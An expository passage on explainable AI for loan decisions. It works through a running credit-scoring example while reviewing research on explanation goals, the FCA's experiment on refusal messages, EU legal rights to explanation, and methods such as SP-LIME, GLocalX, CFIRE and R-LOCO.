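Lombrozo also points out that explanations probably have several functions and that these can compete, which complicates the argument. The explanation that persuades people best may not be the one that lets them predict best. Tests can show how well an explanation serves each function, but not which function should count. A lender that wants fewer complaints could run a sound test and find that a vague, soothing letter works best. The criterion rules out that letter only because it refers to the recipient's goal rather than the lender's.

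Fit to a goal also cannot replace truth, so faithfulness has to remain a separate requirement. An applicant who just wants to feel better might be well served by the false letter about unstable employment. Van Fraassen, who did much to bring human interests into the theory of explanation, insisted that our interest in having certain questions answered gives us a reason to use a theory that answers them, but no reason to think the theory is true.

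### Measuring what the recipient gains

Harding and colleagues propose a formula for how good an explanation is. They imagine a listener who has a decision to make and is unsure about some causal facts, and a speaker who knows the facts and wants to help. The explanation is good to the extent that it leads the listener to act more successfully:

goodness(m) = Σₐ P(a | m) × R(a) − Σₐ P(a) × R(a)

Here m is the explanation and a is an action the listener could take. P(a | m) is the probability that the listener takes the action after hearing the explanation, and P(a) is the probability without it. R(a) is how much the action would actually benefit the listener.

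Suppose the refused applicant cannot raise their income this year. They can either use their savings to cut their debt ratio to 25%, or keep the savings and stay longer in their job, hoping the lender rewards stable employment. They have no idea which would work, so they are equally likely to do either. Only paying off debts would get them the loan. If the loan is worth 1 and a second refusal 0, their expected value without an explanation is 0.5.

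"With a debt ratio of 25% you would have got the loan" makes the applicant choose correctly, so its goodness is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. "With an income of £42,000 you would have got the loan" is equally true, but if it leaves them as unsure as before, its goodness is zero. The statement about income would be better for an applicant who was choosing between two jobs and had no savings.

An explanation's goodness can also be negative. If a faithful attribution persuades an applicant to spend two years raising their income to the average, and the lender then refuses them again, the applicant might have been better off without the explanation.

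The formula distinguishes how useful an answer is from how informative it is. In an example from Harding and colleagues, a house burns down because it had a thatched roof and there was a drought. A neighbour knows about both, but not whether either causes fires. Mentioning either the roof or the drought would rule out one of the four causal possibilities the neighbour is considering, so the two answers are equally informative. But the neighbour also has a thatched roof and is wondering whether to replace it, so the answer about the roof is more useful.

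Listeners also learn from what a helpful speaker leaves out. Someone who forgot a friend's birthday last week arrives late to meet that friend and asks a third person why the friend is cross. The answer "Because you were late" mentions a cause they already knew about, but it lets them infer that the forgotten birthday was not a cause. Likewise, an applicant whose refusal letter says their debt ratio was too high will naturally conclude that their income was acceptable. That conclusion is misleading for the lender's formula, because a higher income would also have changed the decision.

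Harding and colleagues suggest that a speaker who does not know the listener's goal can assume the listener wants to be able to change the outcome in as many circumstances as possible. The speaker can then mention the cause that would best allow this. This default might be a sensible starting point for a lender that writes to thousands of strangers, although the best cause on average will be the wrong one for some of them.

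The account reproduces several patterns that psychologists had already found, including the preference for abnormal causes, but the paper reports no new experiment and describes its examples as toy ones. To use the formula, a lender would have to know what applicants can do and what each action is worth to them, and lenders rarely know this. The account also assumes that the speaker wants to help. A lender may prefer an explanation that discourages appeals, and applicants who believe the lender is trying to help will draw the wrong conclusions from what the explanation leaves out.

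### The case for several kinds of explanation in AI

If explanations serve different goals, there may be no single standard for judging them. Yao (2021), in *Explanatory Pluralism in Explainable AI*, draws this conclusion for AI systems. Yao starts from the interventionist idea that causes are things people can use to change an outcome, and distinguishes four kinds of explanation by the change that each one helps someone to make:

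- *Diagnostic explanations* identify what in a model led to a particular output, so that someone can change that output. Shapley values belong here.
- *Expectation explanations* describe how a model behaves in general, so that someone can choose or redesign it. The rule that the lender approves anyone whose income in thousands is at least 10 plus 0.8 times their debt ratio is an example.
- *Explication explanations* present an output in a way that a particular person can understand.
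- *Role explanations* concern the model's place in an organisation or society, including who reviews its decisions and which regulations apply. They help people to change how an organisation uses the model.

Yao holds that none of the four kinds of explanation can replace the others. If a patient receives the wrong medicine, showing that the prescriber was a doctor is not enough, because a qualified doctor can still misread a test. But if the question is whether that person was entitled to prescribe at all, their qualification is what matters. The four kinds can still depend on one another. For example, an explanation that a refused applicant easily understands is no good if the diagnosis behind it is wrong.

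Yao also recommends calling tools such as Shapley values "AI model diagnostics", to avoid giving them too much authority. Yao compares them to a flight recorder. Investigators need its data after a crash, but they also examine the crew, maintenance and regulations before they explain what happened and recommend changes.

This pluralism goes further than the account by Harding and colleagues, in which the causal relation is always the same and the recipient's goal determines only which causes to mention. The simpler account seems sufficient for most questions about a refusal. It is less adequate for requests for justification, which no list of causes can satisfy but Yao's role explanations can accommodate.

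Role explanations are also the hardest of the four to evaluate. Yao leaves the choice of measures to later work and expects the social sciences to supply many of them. A researcher can check a diagnosis by changing an input and rerunning the model. For a role explanation, a researcher could learn something about the lender's procedures by counting how many refusals a human reviewer overturns, but couldn't use any count to settle whether the lender should use the score.

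## Matching the explanation to the purpose of the person who asks

To fit an explanation to its recipient, a lender has to know who is asking and what they plan to do with it. An applicant who was refused may want to understand the decision, contest it, or get a different result next time. The official who uses the automated system has to decide whether to follow its output. An auditor checks whether the system treats people fairly, and a developer looks for faults in it.

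### From the purpose to the form of explanation

The refused applicant has an income of £30,000 and a debt ratio of 40%, and scored 39, below the 45 the lender required. For each purpose, the table gives an explanation that would serve it and one that would not.

| Who asks, and why | Question | Serves the purpose | Fails it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applicant, to understand | Why refused instead of approved? | Both inputs, how they combine, and the threshold | "You are a high-risk applicant" |
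| Applicant, to contest the data | Which figures did you use? | The two figures and the source of each | "£42,000 would have been enough" |
| Applicant, to contest the rule | Should the decision depend on this? | The formula, the reasons for it, and what it ignores | The attribution of −5 and −4 |
| Applicant, to obtain recourse | What could I change? | A sufficient change that this person could make | The attribution of −5 and −4 |
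| Loan officer, to decide whether to follow the score | What does the score miss here? | The inputs, how recent they are, and how reliable scores near 45 are | "£42,000 would have been enough" |
| Auditor, to check for discrimination | Do some groups fare worse, and why? | The formula and its results for many applicants | Any account of one refusal |
| Developer, to find faults | Does the model work as intended? | Attributions for many cases, especially odd ones | A simplified summary |

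Suppose the lender's records still include a debt that the applicant has repaid, and the true debt ratio is 25%. The correct score is then 45, so the applicant should have got the loan. The explanation "With an income of £42,000 you would have got the loan" is still true of the model given the wrong debt ratio. But the applicant may spend years looking for better pay because of it, when they could have spotted the mistake at once from a list of the figures used.

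An applicant who wants to contest the rule needs different information. Someone with £50,000 in savings might object that the formula ignores savings. The attribution gives numbers only to the formula's inputs, so the applicant would have to notice on their own that savings are missing. They may also want the lender to justify counting debts at all.

The loan officer may know things the formula does not use. If the applicant starts a £45,000 job next month, the new income would raise the score to 46.5. The officer can allow for this only if they know that the £30,000 on the form is last year's income.

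Attributions can be very helpful to a developer, even though they serve applicants badly when planning a new application. Suppose an update to the lender's website starts recording debt ratios as fractions, so that 40% becomes 0.4. The refused applicant now scores 54.84 and gets the loan. The attribution shows that the debt ratio contributed +11.84, although this person's debts are heavier than average. Anyone who knows that debts should lower the score will see that something has gone wrong.

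An applicant may not know at first which of these purposes they have. Someone who finds a wrong figure will contest it, while someone whose figures are right may want to understand the rule or seek recourse. So it makes sense for a refusal letter to begin with the figures the lender used, which are easy to list.

### Four steps from a question to an answer

*Evaluation Framework*, a chapter of the 2022 thesis *Revisiting Shapley Values*, proposes a procedure for matching explanations to purposes. Its principle is that an explanation is better the more closely it fits the objectives of the recipient. The chapter prefers this to treating human explanations as the gold standard, which is how it interprets Miller. It adapts the procedure from a framework that Luke Merrick and Ankur Taly published in 2020:

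1. The explainer and the recipient specify the question.
2. The explainer chooses a method that answers that question.
3. The explainer generates the explanation and gives it to the recipient.
4. They interpret and evaluate it together, and start again if necessary.

The first step can be hard because a question may be ambiguous. If the applicant asks, "Would I have got the loan with an income of £37,500?", the answer is no if only the figure on the form had changed, but may be yes if their pay had actually risen, as the recourse calculation showed. According to the chapter, the explainer is responsible for clearing up such ambiguities.

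The choice of method depends on the question. A lender without a causal model of people's finances cannot answer a question about a real rise in pay, so it should agree with the recipient on one it can answer. According to the chapter, explainers should consider from the start which questions they can answer, how much time is available, how expert the recipient is, and whether the recipient would accept the method's assumptions.

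Many methods estimate explanations from samples, which can introduce new errors, and a biased estimate may not answer the question that the two people agreed on. In the last step, the lender could ask the applicant what they now plan to do. If the applicant mentions working overtime to reach the average income, they have probably misread an attribution as advice.

Few lenders could hold such a conversation with everyone they refuse. The chapter acknowledges that explainers who cannot speak to recipients may have to assume what those recipients want. For the first step, lenders could instead let applicants choose between questions on a web page, such as "Which figures did you use?" and "What could I change?" The chapter does not test its procedure on recipients, so it is unknown how much it would help them.

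A more recent procedure also makes the goal explicit but gives the designer more control over it. Naveed, Shajalal and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging Mental Models for Human-Centered Explanations*, propose six steps, which they tried on a program that detects fake product reviews:

1. Define the model.
2. Find out how users think about the task.
3. Translate the model's result into terms that users understand.
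4. Define the goals of the explanation.
5. Adapt the explanation to those goals and to the situation.
6. Test it with people.

The researchers interviewed ten people about how they recognise fake reviews, and used their answers to instruct a large language model to write the explanations. In a comparison with 166 participants, people found these explanations easier to understand, more satisfying and more persuasive than highlighting the words that most influenced the program, and said they helped more with decisions.

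These are measures of perceived quality. Persuasiveness is a doubtful goal for the recipient, since a persuasive explanation of a wrong verdict does harm. Building explanations from users' own ways of thinking is also risky. For example, people look for personal detail in a review, but the program may have relied on something else. An explanation about personal detail would then seem natural but misrepresent how the program reached its verdict.

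### The Financial Conduct Authority's experiment

The best evidence on which explanations help people contest a decision comes from the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates financial firms in the UK. In *Credit where credit is due*, Belton, Bogiatzis-Gibbons and colleagues (2025) asked 8,860 UK adults to imagine applying for a credit card. For each of five applications, participants saw a profile to treat as true, the decision, and a message from the lender explaining how an algorithm had helped to make it. They then accepted or challenged the decision, and earned money for correct answers.

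The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of four kinds of explanation:

- *Data-centric*: all six items of data available to the algorithm, with the source of each and the average for past applicants. It included a warning that the algorithm does not always consider every item.
- *Features-based*: only the items the algorithm had considered, how important each was, and whether it had raised or lowered the chance of approval.
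- *Combination*: the features-based explanation with the sources and averages added.
- *Combination plus rule*: the same again, with the exact rule that the algorithm had applied. One such rule was to reject anyone with more than 0.5 debt collection accounts opened against them in the past 24 months, which in practice means one or more.

The decisions came from a simple model that the researchers had built from real credit files. It correctly accepted one application, correctly refused another and wrongly refused three. In one of the wrong refusals, the lender's data included a debt collection account that was not in the applicant's profile. In another, the model gave too much weight to a single debt collection account and refused a person because of it, despite an income of £180,000. In the third, it did not take into account an income of £280,000.

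The first column of results gives the percentage of people who judged each decision correctly with the data-centric explanation. The other columns give the difference from that figure in percentage points.

| Decision | Data-centric | Features-based | Combination | Combination plus rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All five | 82% | −3 | −4 | −7 |
| Correct acceptance | 96% | +1 | +1 | 0 |
| Correct refusal | 94% | +1 | 0 | 0 |
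| Wrong data | 92% | +2 | +2 | 0 |
| Too much weight on one feature | 77% | −6 | −6 | −18 |
| Relevant feature ignored | 51% | −11 | −15 | −20 |

Listing the available data worked best on average, because it helped people to challenge faulty decision logic. It made them slightly worse at spotting wrong data, but more than 90% of every group still spotted it. According to the FCA's *Annex. Credit where credit is due* (2025), the researchers designed the experiment to detect differences of five points, a threshold they chose as meaningful after consulting policy and academic experts. The two-point loss on wrong data and the overall gaps of three and four points are below that threshold, but all the gaps for faulty logic are above it.

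The two combinations differ only in the rule, so comparing them shows its effect most clearly. Adding the rule lowered the share of people who challenged the over-reliance on one feature from 71% to 59%. The share fell from 36% to 31% for the ignored feature and from 95% to 93% for wrong data. The rule did not significantly change judgements of the two correct decisions.

Belton and colleagues suggest that when people see a rule, they check whether the lender followed it and stop asking whether the rule is sensible. They also suggest that a wrong figure is easier to spot in a shorter list. They did not design the experiment to test either idea.

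The contents of the messages may also explain part of the data-centric group's advantage. The data-centric message showed the applicant's income of £180,000 beside an average of £43,166, while the other three left income out because the algorithm had not considered it. Everyone could see the income in the profile, but only the data-centric group saw how unusual it was. This difference cannot explain the harm done by adding the rule, since neither combination mentioned income. The data-centric group was also not simply more inclined to object, because its members accepted the correct refusal about as often as everyone else.

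Yet only 62% of the data-centric group thought they had enough information, compared with 12 to 16 points more in the other groups. The other groups were also more confident, by 4 to 6 points over the data-centric group's 72%. People were asked how confident they would feel to disagree with a decision they thought was wrong, so their answers reflect willingness to object more than belief in their own accuracy. Even so, the other groups objected less often to the two refusals with faulty logic.

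A lender that tested its letters by asking customers for their opinions would have picked the wrong one for this purpose. *Unintended effects of algorithmic transparency* reports a related danger, that just knowing an explanation is available can give consumers a false sense of understanding.

People given the data-centric explanation did much worse at a different task, in which they saw the correctly refused application and chose the change to the profile that would most likely get it accepted. In this group 67% chose correctly, compared with 83% to 85% in the others. Belton and colleagues expected this, since the data-centric message did not show which items were important. They classify the question as a test of comprehension, but it is also close to what an applicant seeking recourse needs to know. The explanation that best helped people contest faulty logic was the worst for working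 out what to change. This is better evidence for fitting explanations to purposes than the small differences in ratings that Vasilyeva and colleagues found, because it measures what people could do.

The experiment has limits that affect how far a real lender should rely on it. No group judged the decisions without an explanation, so the results cannot show that any of the four explanations was better than none. The average also depends on the mix of mistakes. Two of the five decisions involved faulty logic. A lender whose mistakes nearly all came from wrong data might do slightly better with the features-based explanation.

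Some of the "wrong" refusals may also have been justified. The applicant who earned £280,000 had a late payment, was using 80% of their credit limit and had paid off only 2% of their credit. The researchers counted the refusal as a mistake because it did not match their prediction of who would miss payments, but a cautious lender might defend it.

### What officials do with explanations

An official usually has a case to decide and other evidence to consider, so an explanation can do harm by drawing attention to the wrong thing. *The Duet of Representations and How Explanations Exacerbate It* (2024) reports a field experiment in which counsellors at a public employment service used a machine-learning model as a decision aid. Wan, Belo and colleagues argue there that explanations can direct an official's attention to a feature that conflicts with what the official already believes, and away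 from other relevant features, so that the official gives that feature too large a causal role. A loan officer who thinks that debts hardly matter might dwell on the −4 for debt and overlook the low income.

Two years later, for *Evaluating Actionability in Explainable AI* (2026), Mansi, Kim and Riedl asked nine doctors and five teachers what they would do with explanations and what information they would need, in interviews averaging 72 minutes. The doctors imagined choosing a patient's drug dose with the help of an AI system, and the teachers imagined placing students in computer science courses. Both groups looked at a mock screen and described what they would want its buttons to do.

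From the interviews, the researchers compiled a catalogue of 60 actions, which they divided into three groups:

- *Interactions with the AI system* (13 actions), such as asking it for more information.
- *External actions* (17), such as phoning a pharmacist or consulting another teacher.
- *Mental state actions* (30), such as comparing the recommendation with one's own knowledge, thinking of alternatives, or deciding not to use the system.

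Of the 2,660 instances that Mansi and colleagues counted, 2,190 (82%) were mental state actions. They include these because changes in what people think affect what they do next. That is reasonable, but including them makes it easy to call an explanation actionable. For example, one doctor said that information about the model's variables would increase their trust in the model, which counts as an action whether or not the model deserves that trust.

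The catalogue also has 12 categories of information that participants wanted. They most often wanted cross-references to sources they already relied on, such as medical guidelines and teaching standards. They also wanted to know who had built the system, what other users had decided and why, and how their decisions would affect patients or students. When a system made a mistake, they wanted to know how to report it and how soon someone would fix it, and a doctor suggested 20 minutes for a medical question. One teacher, given an accuracy of 95%, asked what would happen to the other 5% and whether they would know how to correct the error.

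Attributions and counterfactuals mainly supply two of the 12 categories, namely how the model's variables relate to its output and what the model would do with different inputs. A loan officer with the same needs as these participants would also want the lender's guidelines, notes on similar cases, and the phone number of someone who could correct a record.

Participants did not distinguish the model from its explanations or its screen. If a loan officer complains that "the system" is unhelpful, the developer has to find out which part they mean. Mansi and colleagues call their findings formative, and the evidence is thin for a general catalogue. Fourteen people described what they would do in an imagined case, and none took part as the patient or student the decision would affect.

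### When the explainer wants something else

A company that refuses a customer may mainly want fewer complaints, rather than to help the customer. The working paper *Denied by an (Unexplainable) Algorithm*, from the early 2020s, studied explanations that give an algorithm's purpose without revealing how it works. The researchers describe the experiments in the INSEAD Knowledge article *How to Appease Your Customers After Your Algorithm Rejects Them*.

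Researchers worked with an online shopping platform whose algorithm blocked purchases when it estimated that the buyer's account held too little money. The usual message gave unspecified "customer-related issues" as the reason. For every seventh of 16,399 blocked purchases, the platform added a sentence explaining that it had blocked the purchase to ensure its customers' financial well-being.

Every customer who received only the usual message contacted customer support. Those who also read the purpose were 7.4% less likely to do so, or roughly 170 fewer enquiries from about 2,300 blocked purchases. The platform also resolved their enquiries nearly two hours faster on average, and they completed their purchases as often as the others. But a customer whose purchase the algorithm had blocked by mistake had good reason to complain, and the sentence stating the purpose gave them no way to discover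 the mistake.

In laboratory experiments, participants took a test of visual perception and then were told where they had gone wrong, given only a general purpose, or given no explanation. Among those who could retake the test, the people told where they had gone wrong were more satisfied and more likely to retake it than the others. When participants could not retake the test, the two kinds of explanation were equally satisfying. This agrees with the idea of contextual utility, since people valued information about how the decision worked more when they could use it. Refused loan applicants can usually apply again, so lenders should not expect a purpose alone to satisfy them.

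Another experiment surprised participants with extra questions at the end. Some read the explanation that the researchers had singled them out to get more work without extra pay. Even these participants were more satisfied than those who read no explanation.

In the final experiment, all participants learned the purpose of the extra questions. They did not find the explanation fairer or more satisfying when it also gave a clear account of how the algorithm had selected people. They found it less fair and less satisfying when it also said that the algorithm was too complicated to explain, so companies have some incentive not to admit this.

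An earlier abstract of *Denied by an (Unexplainable) Algorithm* warns that people see explanations of an algorithm's purpose as fair, although an algorithm with a fair goal may work unfairly. For example, a lender could refuse everyone from a poor district and truthfully write in its refusal letter that it does so to protect customers from debts they cannot afford. Customers might well find this fair, because the letter would not mention that the lender used postcodes.

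The researchers recommend that regulators teach consumers that an algorithm's mechanism may not match its goal. Consumers would then suspect a problem but have no way to check for it. Requiring companies to disclose something about the mechanism would address the problem more directly.

Later research suggests that companies still have an incentive to explain the purpose of a decision. Sarantopoulos, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *AI Service Rejection and its Impact on Customer Satisfaction*, report three experiments in which consumers were generally less satisfied when an AI system rejected them than when a person did, because they blamed the AI more. Explaining why the company had made the decision reduced this effect more than explaining how it was made.

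*Evaluation Framework* recognises that the two sides' objectives may conflict and puts the recipient's first. Companies could follow that rule voluntarily, but the shopping platform's results show that they may have a financial reason not to.

### What European law requires

In the European Union, a company cannot always explain only its purpose. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions about them. On 27 February 2025, the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) clarified this right in Case C-203/22, *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (CJEU, 2025).

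A mobile phone operator refused a customer, known as CK, a contract costing €10 a month, based on an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025) reports that CK's credit score was good, so there was an obvious reason to ask how the assessment had worked.

The Court held that a person in this position can demand an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to their data. Paragraph 66 of the judgment, quoted in Datenschutz-Notizen's *ECJ judgement on credit scoring*, requires the explanation to be concise, intelligible and easy to access. IDPC, Malta's data protection authority, adds that the person must be able to understand which of their data the company used. The purpose of the explanation is to let the person understand and challenge the decision, according to the Court's press release,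 *Automated credit assessment* (CJEU, 2025).

Data Protection Hub's *CJEU, judgment of 27 February 2025, C-203/22, Dun & Bradstreet Austria* points out that people have a right to an explanation, not to the algorithm itself. If a company objects that an explanation would reveal trade secrets, a court or authority can examine the information in private. The Court also considered that a complex formula would not be enough, and that it might be appropriate to tell people how far different data would have changed the result, which is close to a counterfactual explanation.

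Article 86 of the EU's AI Act, reproduced in *EU AI Act*, gives people a separate right to an explanation of decisions that an organisation bases on output from certain high-risk AI systems. The right applies when a decision has legal or similarly significant effects on a person who considers that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. That person can obtain a clear and meaningful explanation of the AI system's role in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision. The right covers decisions that a human makes with the help of a score, whereas the GDPR right mainly concerns decisions without meaningful human involvement.

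Systems that assess people's creditworthiness are high-risk, according to Leaseurope's *New application dates high risk AI system rules*, but a refused applicant may not yet be able to use Article 86. The right was originally due to apply from 2 August 2026, according to *Article 86*, but a 2026 amendment then postponed rules for high-risk systems. Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027*, and the Slovenian regulator AKOS, in *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, both give 2 December 2027 as the new date for the group that includes credit scoring.

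The amendment may not have delayed Article 86. According to *Digital Omnibus AI*, by the law firm SRD Rechtsanwälte, the general starting date stayed at 2 August 2026 and only some obligations moved. In the original proposal, as set out in William Fry's *EU Digital Omnibus Proposal Key AI Proposals* (2025), the delay covers the first three sections of Chapter III, while Article 86 is in Chapter IX. If the final law kept that wording, the right has applied since August 2026.

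Even then, the delayed sections include the rule that classifies credit-scoring systems as high-risk. A lender could therefore argue that the right doesn't cover these systems until December 2027. An applicant would be safer relying on the GDPR until then.

The purpose sentence from the shopping platform would not satisfy the Court's test, because it does not state which data the company used or how. The data-centric explanation from the FCA's experiment might also fall short, because it listed all the data available to the algorithm without identifying which data it had used. Yet that explanation was the best at helping people challenge faulty logic. The explanation that included the exact rule came closest to "the procedure and principles actually applied", but people who read it challenged faulty logic least often.

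A lender might meet both needs by listing all the available data and marking the items the algorithm used. An applicant could then see that the lender knew about an income of £280,000 and ignored it. The FCA's researchers did not test this version, since both combinations they tested left out the unused items.

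## Ways to join local and global explanations

Suppose the lender changes its formula for the 20% of applicants who have a short credit history. Their income now gets a weight of 0.1 instead of 0.5, and they start from 56 points instead of 40, so people on the average income score the same as before:

- *Ordinary history*: score = 40 + 0.5 × income − 0.4 × debt ratio
- *Short history*: score = 56 + 0.1 × income − 0.4 × debt ratio

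Incomes and debts vary in the same way in both groups. Averaged over all applicants, an extra £1,000 of income adds 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.42 points. This is a correct global explanation of income's effect, although no individual applicant's score rises by that amount.

A short-history applicant with an income of £30,000 and a debt ratio of 40% scores 43, two points too low for a loan. If they trust the global account, they will expect £10,000 more income to add 4.2 points and get them the loan. It would add only one point, and the lender would refuse them again. Lowering their debt ratio to 35% would be enough.

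A local explanation of someone else's refusal is even worse for the short-history applicant. An ordinary applicant with the same figures scores 39 and can correctly learn that their income has a weight of 0.5. Anyone who generalises from that case will wrongly expect an extra £10,000 of income to add five points for the short-history applicant too.

Both explanations are accurate for the cases they cover. *Explaining Neural Networks in Preference Learning* (2026) treats local and global explanations alike, as simple models that closely approximate a complicated one over a smaller or larger region. The mistakes in the loan example come from using an explanation outside its region, or from assuming that an average holds everywhere within it.

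### Averaging attributions over many people

The usual way to build a global account from Shapley values is to average their sizes:

importance of input k = (1/n) × Σᵢ |φₖ(xᵢ)|

Here n is the number of people and φₖ(xᵢ) is the Shapley value of input k for person i. The absolute value bars remove minus signs. Without them, the values for people above and below the average would cancel, and every input in the loan example would have an importance of zero. The output is a ranking of the inputs.

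For the refused short-history applicant, the Shapley value of income depends on whether the program reveals income or credit history first. If income comes first, the program can't yet determine which weight applies, so it uses the average weight and gets −4.2. If history comes first, it gets −1. The Shapley value is the average, −2.6. For the ordinary applicant, the two figures are −4.2 and −5, which average −4.6.

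If everyone's income is £10,000 above or below the average, the importance of income is 0.8 × 4.6 + 0.2 × 2.6 = 4.2. If everyone's debt ratio is ten points above or below the average, the importance of debt is 4, so income ranks first. But for short-history applicants, the difference in income changes the score by one point and the difference in debt changes it by four. The ranking is therefore wrong for a fifth of applicants, and readers can't tell this from the ranking alone.

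Averaging Shapley values can also miss effects that cancel within one person's value. Hiabu, Meyer and Wright (2022), in *Unifying local and global model explanations by functional decomposition*, give the example of a model whose output is a + b + 2ab. Both inputs have a mean of zero and a variance of one, and their correlation is 0.3. For a person with a = 1 and b = −0.7, the Shapley value of a is zero, because its own effect of 0.4 cancels its −0.4 share of the joint effect. This person therefore adds nothing to the measured importance of a. Hiabu and colleagues suggest adding up the sizes of the separate effects instead, so that they cannot cancel.

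### Choosing a few representative cases

Instead of averaging local explanations, a program can pick a few for people to read. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME, which explains one output by fitting a simple weighted sum to the model's behaviour near that case. They also introduced SP-LIME, which chooses which of these explanations to show. It needs LIME explanations for a set of cases and a budget B, the number of explanations that someone is willing to read. It then works in three steps:

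1. Make a table W with a row for each case and a column for each input. The entry Wᵢⱼ is the size of input j's weight in the explanation of case i.
2. Give each input an overall importance, Iⱼ = √(Σᵢ Wᵢⱼ).
3. Look for the set V of at most B cases that has the greatest coverage:

coverage(V) = Σⱼ Iⱼ × 1[Wᵢⱼ > 0 for at least one case i in V]

The bracket equals 1 when the condition inside it is true and 0 otherwise, so coverage is the total importance of the inputs that appear in at least one chosen explanation. Finding the best set is impractical when there are many cases, so SP-LIME builds a set by adding the case that increases coverage most at each step. This greedy method guarantees at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the best possible coverage.

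The procedure avoids repetition. In an example with five documents and five words, it first chooses a document whose explanation includes the second and third words. Another document with the same words would add nothing, so it next chooses one whose explanation has new words. In tests with simulated users, Ribeiro and colleagues found that the procedure worked much better than random selection for identifying the better of two models, especially when users saw only a few cases.

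But coverage depends on which inputs appear in the chosen explanations and ignores how their weights differ. Nearly every explanation of the lender's decisions would include income, debt and history, so the first case chosen would cover all three. A second case would add no coverage, whether its income weight was 0.5 or 0.1. If both cases were chosen arbitrarily, 64% of the time they would both be ordinary applicants, and the reader would then see no sign of the other formula.

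SP-LIME is also slow because it needs a LIME explanation for every case before it can choose any, as *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (2021) points out. In 2016, Ribeiro and colleagues needed just under three seconds on a laptop to explain one output of a random forest, a model that combines many decision trees. At three seconds each, 10,000 applicants would take more than eight hours. *L2GTX* (2026), which proposes a method for time-series models, notes that SP-LIME does not combine the explanations it selects. Readers therefore have to work out the general pattern themselves.

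### Merging local rules into a global set

Rules are easier to combine than lists of weights. Setzu, Guidotti and colleagues (2021), in *GLocalX*, start with a local rule for each of many decisions and merge these into a short list that imitates the model. The program repeats four steps:

1. It finds the two most similar sets of rules, judged by how many of the same cases they cover.
2. Where their rules give the same decision, it *joins* them by relaxing their conditions. "Refuse office clerks aged 50 or over" and "refuse anyone aged 40 or over" become "refuse anyone aged 40 or over".
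3. Where they give opposite decisions for the same case, it *cuts* the less accurate rule back to reduce the overlap.
4. It keeps the merged set only if this improves a score that rewards agreement with the model and penalises long rules.

It stops when no merge improves the score, then discards the rules that agree least with the model.

Joining rules can erase a distinction that a short-history applicant needs. Among people with a debt ratio of 40% or more, the lender refuses ordinary applicants with incomes under £42,000 and short-history applicants with incomes under £50,000. Joining these two rules gives "refuse anyone with a debt ratio of 40% or more and an income under £50,000". The joined rule wrongly refuses an ordinary applicant with an income of £45,000 and a debt ratio of 40%, who scores 46.5 and would not be refused under the original rules. GLocalX might still accept the merge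 if, in its score for the merge, the gain in simplicity outweighed the errors.

Cutting can also remove too much. In one of Setzu and colleagues' examples, the stronger rule refuses unemployed people aged 25 or over who ask for at least 10,000. The weaker rule accepts managers aged 20 or over who ask for more than 8,000. After the cut, the weaker rule covers only managers aged 20 to 25 who ask for 8,000 to 10,000. It no longer accepts a 30-year-old manager, although the two rules did not conflict in that case because the manager was not unemployed.

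In a test on reoffending data from the COMPAS program, GLocalX reduced about 1,500 local rules to six. These matched a random forest's predictions in 86% of cases, though the forest itself predicted reoffending correctly only 55% of the time. Six rules are few enough for a reader to notice problems. One rule repeats another with an extra condition, so it adds nothing. Another predicts that men under 45 with at least four prior offences will not reoffend. Yet the people covered by the rules that predict reoffending had 9.9 prior offences on average, compared with 2.8 for the others, so the printed labels may be the wrong way round.

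*CFIRE* (Müller, Toborek and colleagues, 2025) begins with attributions instead of rules. For each possible decision, the program finds combinations of inputs that are often important together. It draws the smallest box around the cases that share each combination, with a lower and an upper limit for each input. If a box contains too many cases with a different decision, the program divides it. Finally, it chooses a small number of boxes that together cover the cases.

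Müller and colleagues tested CFIRE on 700 neural networks, 50 for each of 14 datasets, and it produced usable rules for all but 13 of the networks. They compared it with Anchors, which finds local rules and selects some of them to describe the whole model. The table shows the results for HELOC, a credit dataset. The F1 score combines how often the rules agree with the model and how many cases they cover.

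| Method | F1 score | Average number of rules |
|---|---|---|
| CFIRE | 0.86 | 14 |
| Anchors, limited to as many rules as CFIRE | 0.56 | 14 |
| Anchors, no limit | 0.89 | 68 |

The unlimited version of Anchors is slightly more accurate but needs almost five times as many rules, which few people would read.

CFIRE's rules also depend on which attribution method supplies its input. For one model that predicted whether people had given blood, LIME led to rules about how much they had given and how recently, while integrated gradients led to rules that also used the time since their first donation. Both sets agreed with the model about equally well. CFIRE tries several attribution methods and keeps the most accurate result, but a reader who sees only that result could easily mistake it for the only good description of the model.

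### Splitting the population where effects differ

A regional explanation describes how a model behaves for one group of similar inputs. In the loan example, two groups are enough because the weight of income is the same for everyone within each group, so the group's average describes every member correctly.

Amoukou and Brunel (2026), in *Regional Explanations*, argue that this can be more faithful than an ordinary local explanation. They prove that when a model uses different linear formulas in different regions, a person's Shapley values can include weights from formulas that do not apply to them. That is why the short-history applicant's income got −2.6 when their own formula gives −1. The program averages over orders in which the applicant's history has not yet been included, so the weight of 0.5 affects the result. This happens even when the inputs are independent and the calculation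 is exact.

R-LOCO needs only a table of a model's inputs and outputs, not access to the model. It trains one predictor on all the inputs and others that each leave out one input. For each case, it records how much worse the prediction becomes without each input. It then groups cases with similar records and gives each case its group's average record.

Amoukou and Brunel tested R-LOCO on an artificial model with six inputs. The sixth input determined whether the output was the sum of the first two or of the next two. R-LOCO identified 97% of the inputs that mattered in each case, compared with 53% for LIME and 41% for Shapley values. On a more complicated model with interactions, R-LOCO identified 67%, while the other two methods each identified 44%.

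The 41% is surprisingly low. For the artificial model, exact Shapley values give each active input three-quarters of its value and each inactive input a quarter. Amoukou and Brunel say they left out the sixth input, in which case exact Shapley values should identify about 80% of the active inputs. The theoretical problem is real, but the experiment may make it look worse than it is.

R-LOCO can also fail to find the right groups. Suppose a model outputs b when a is positive and −b when a is negative. Leaving out either input makes the predictions equally bad in both cases, so R-LOCO groups the two cases together, although b has opposite effects in them. Amoukou and Brunel show that recording the direction of the error as well as its size solves this.

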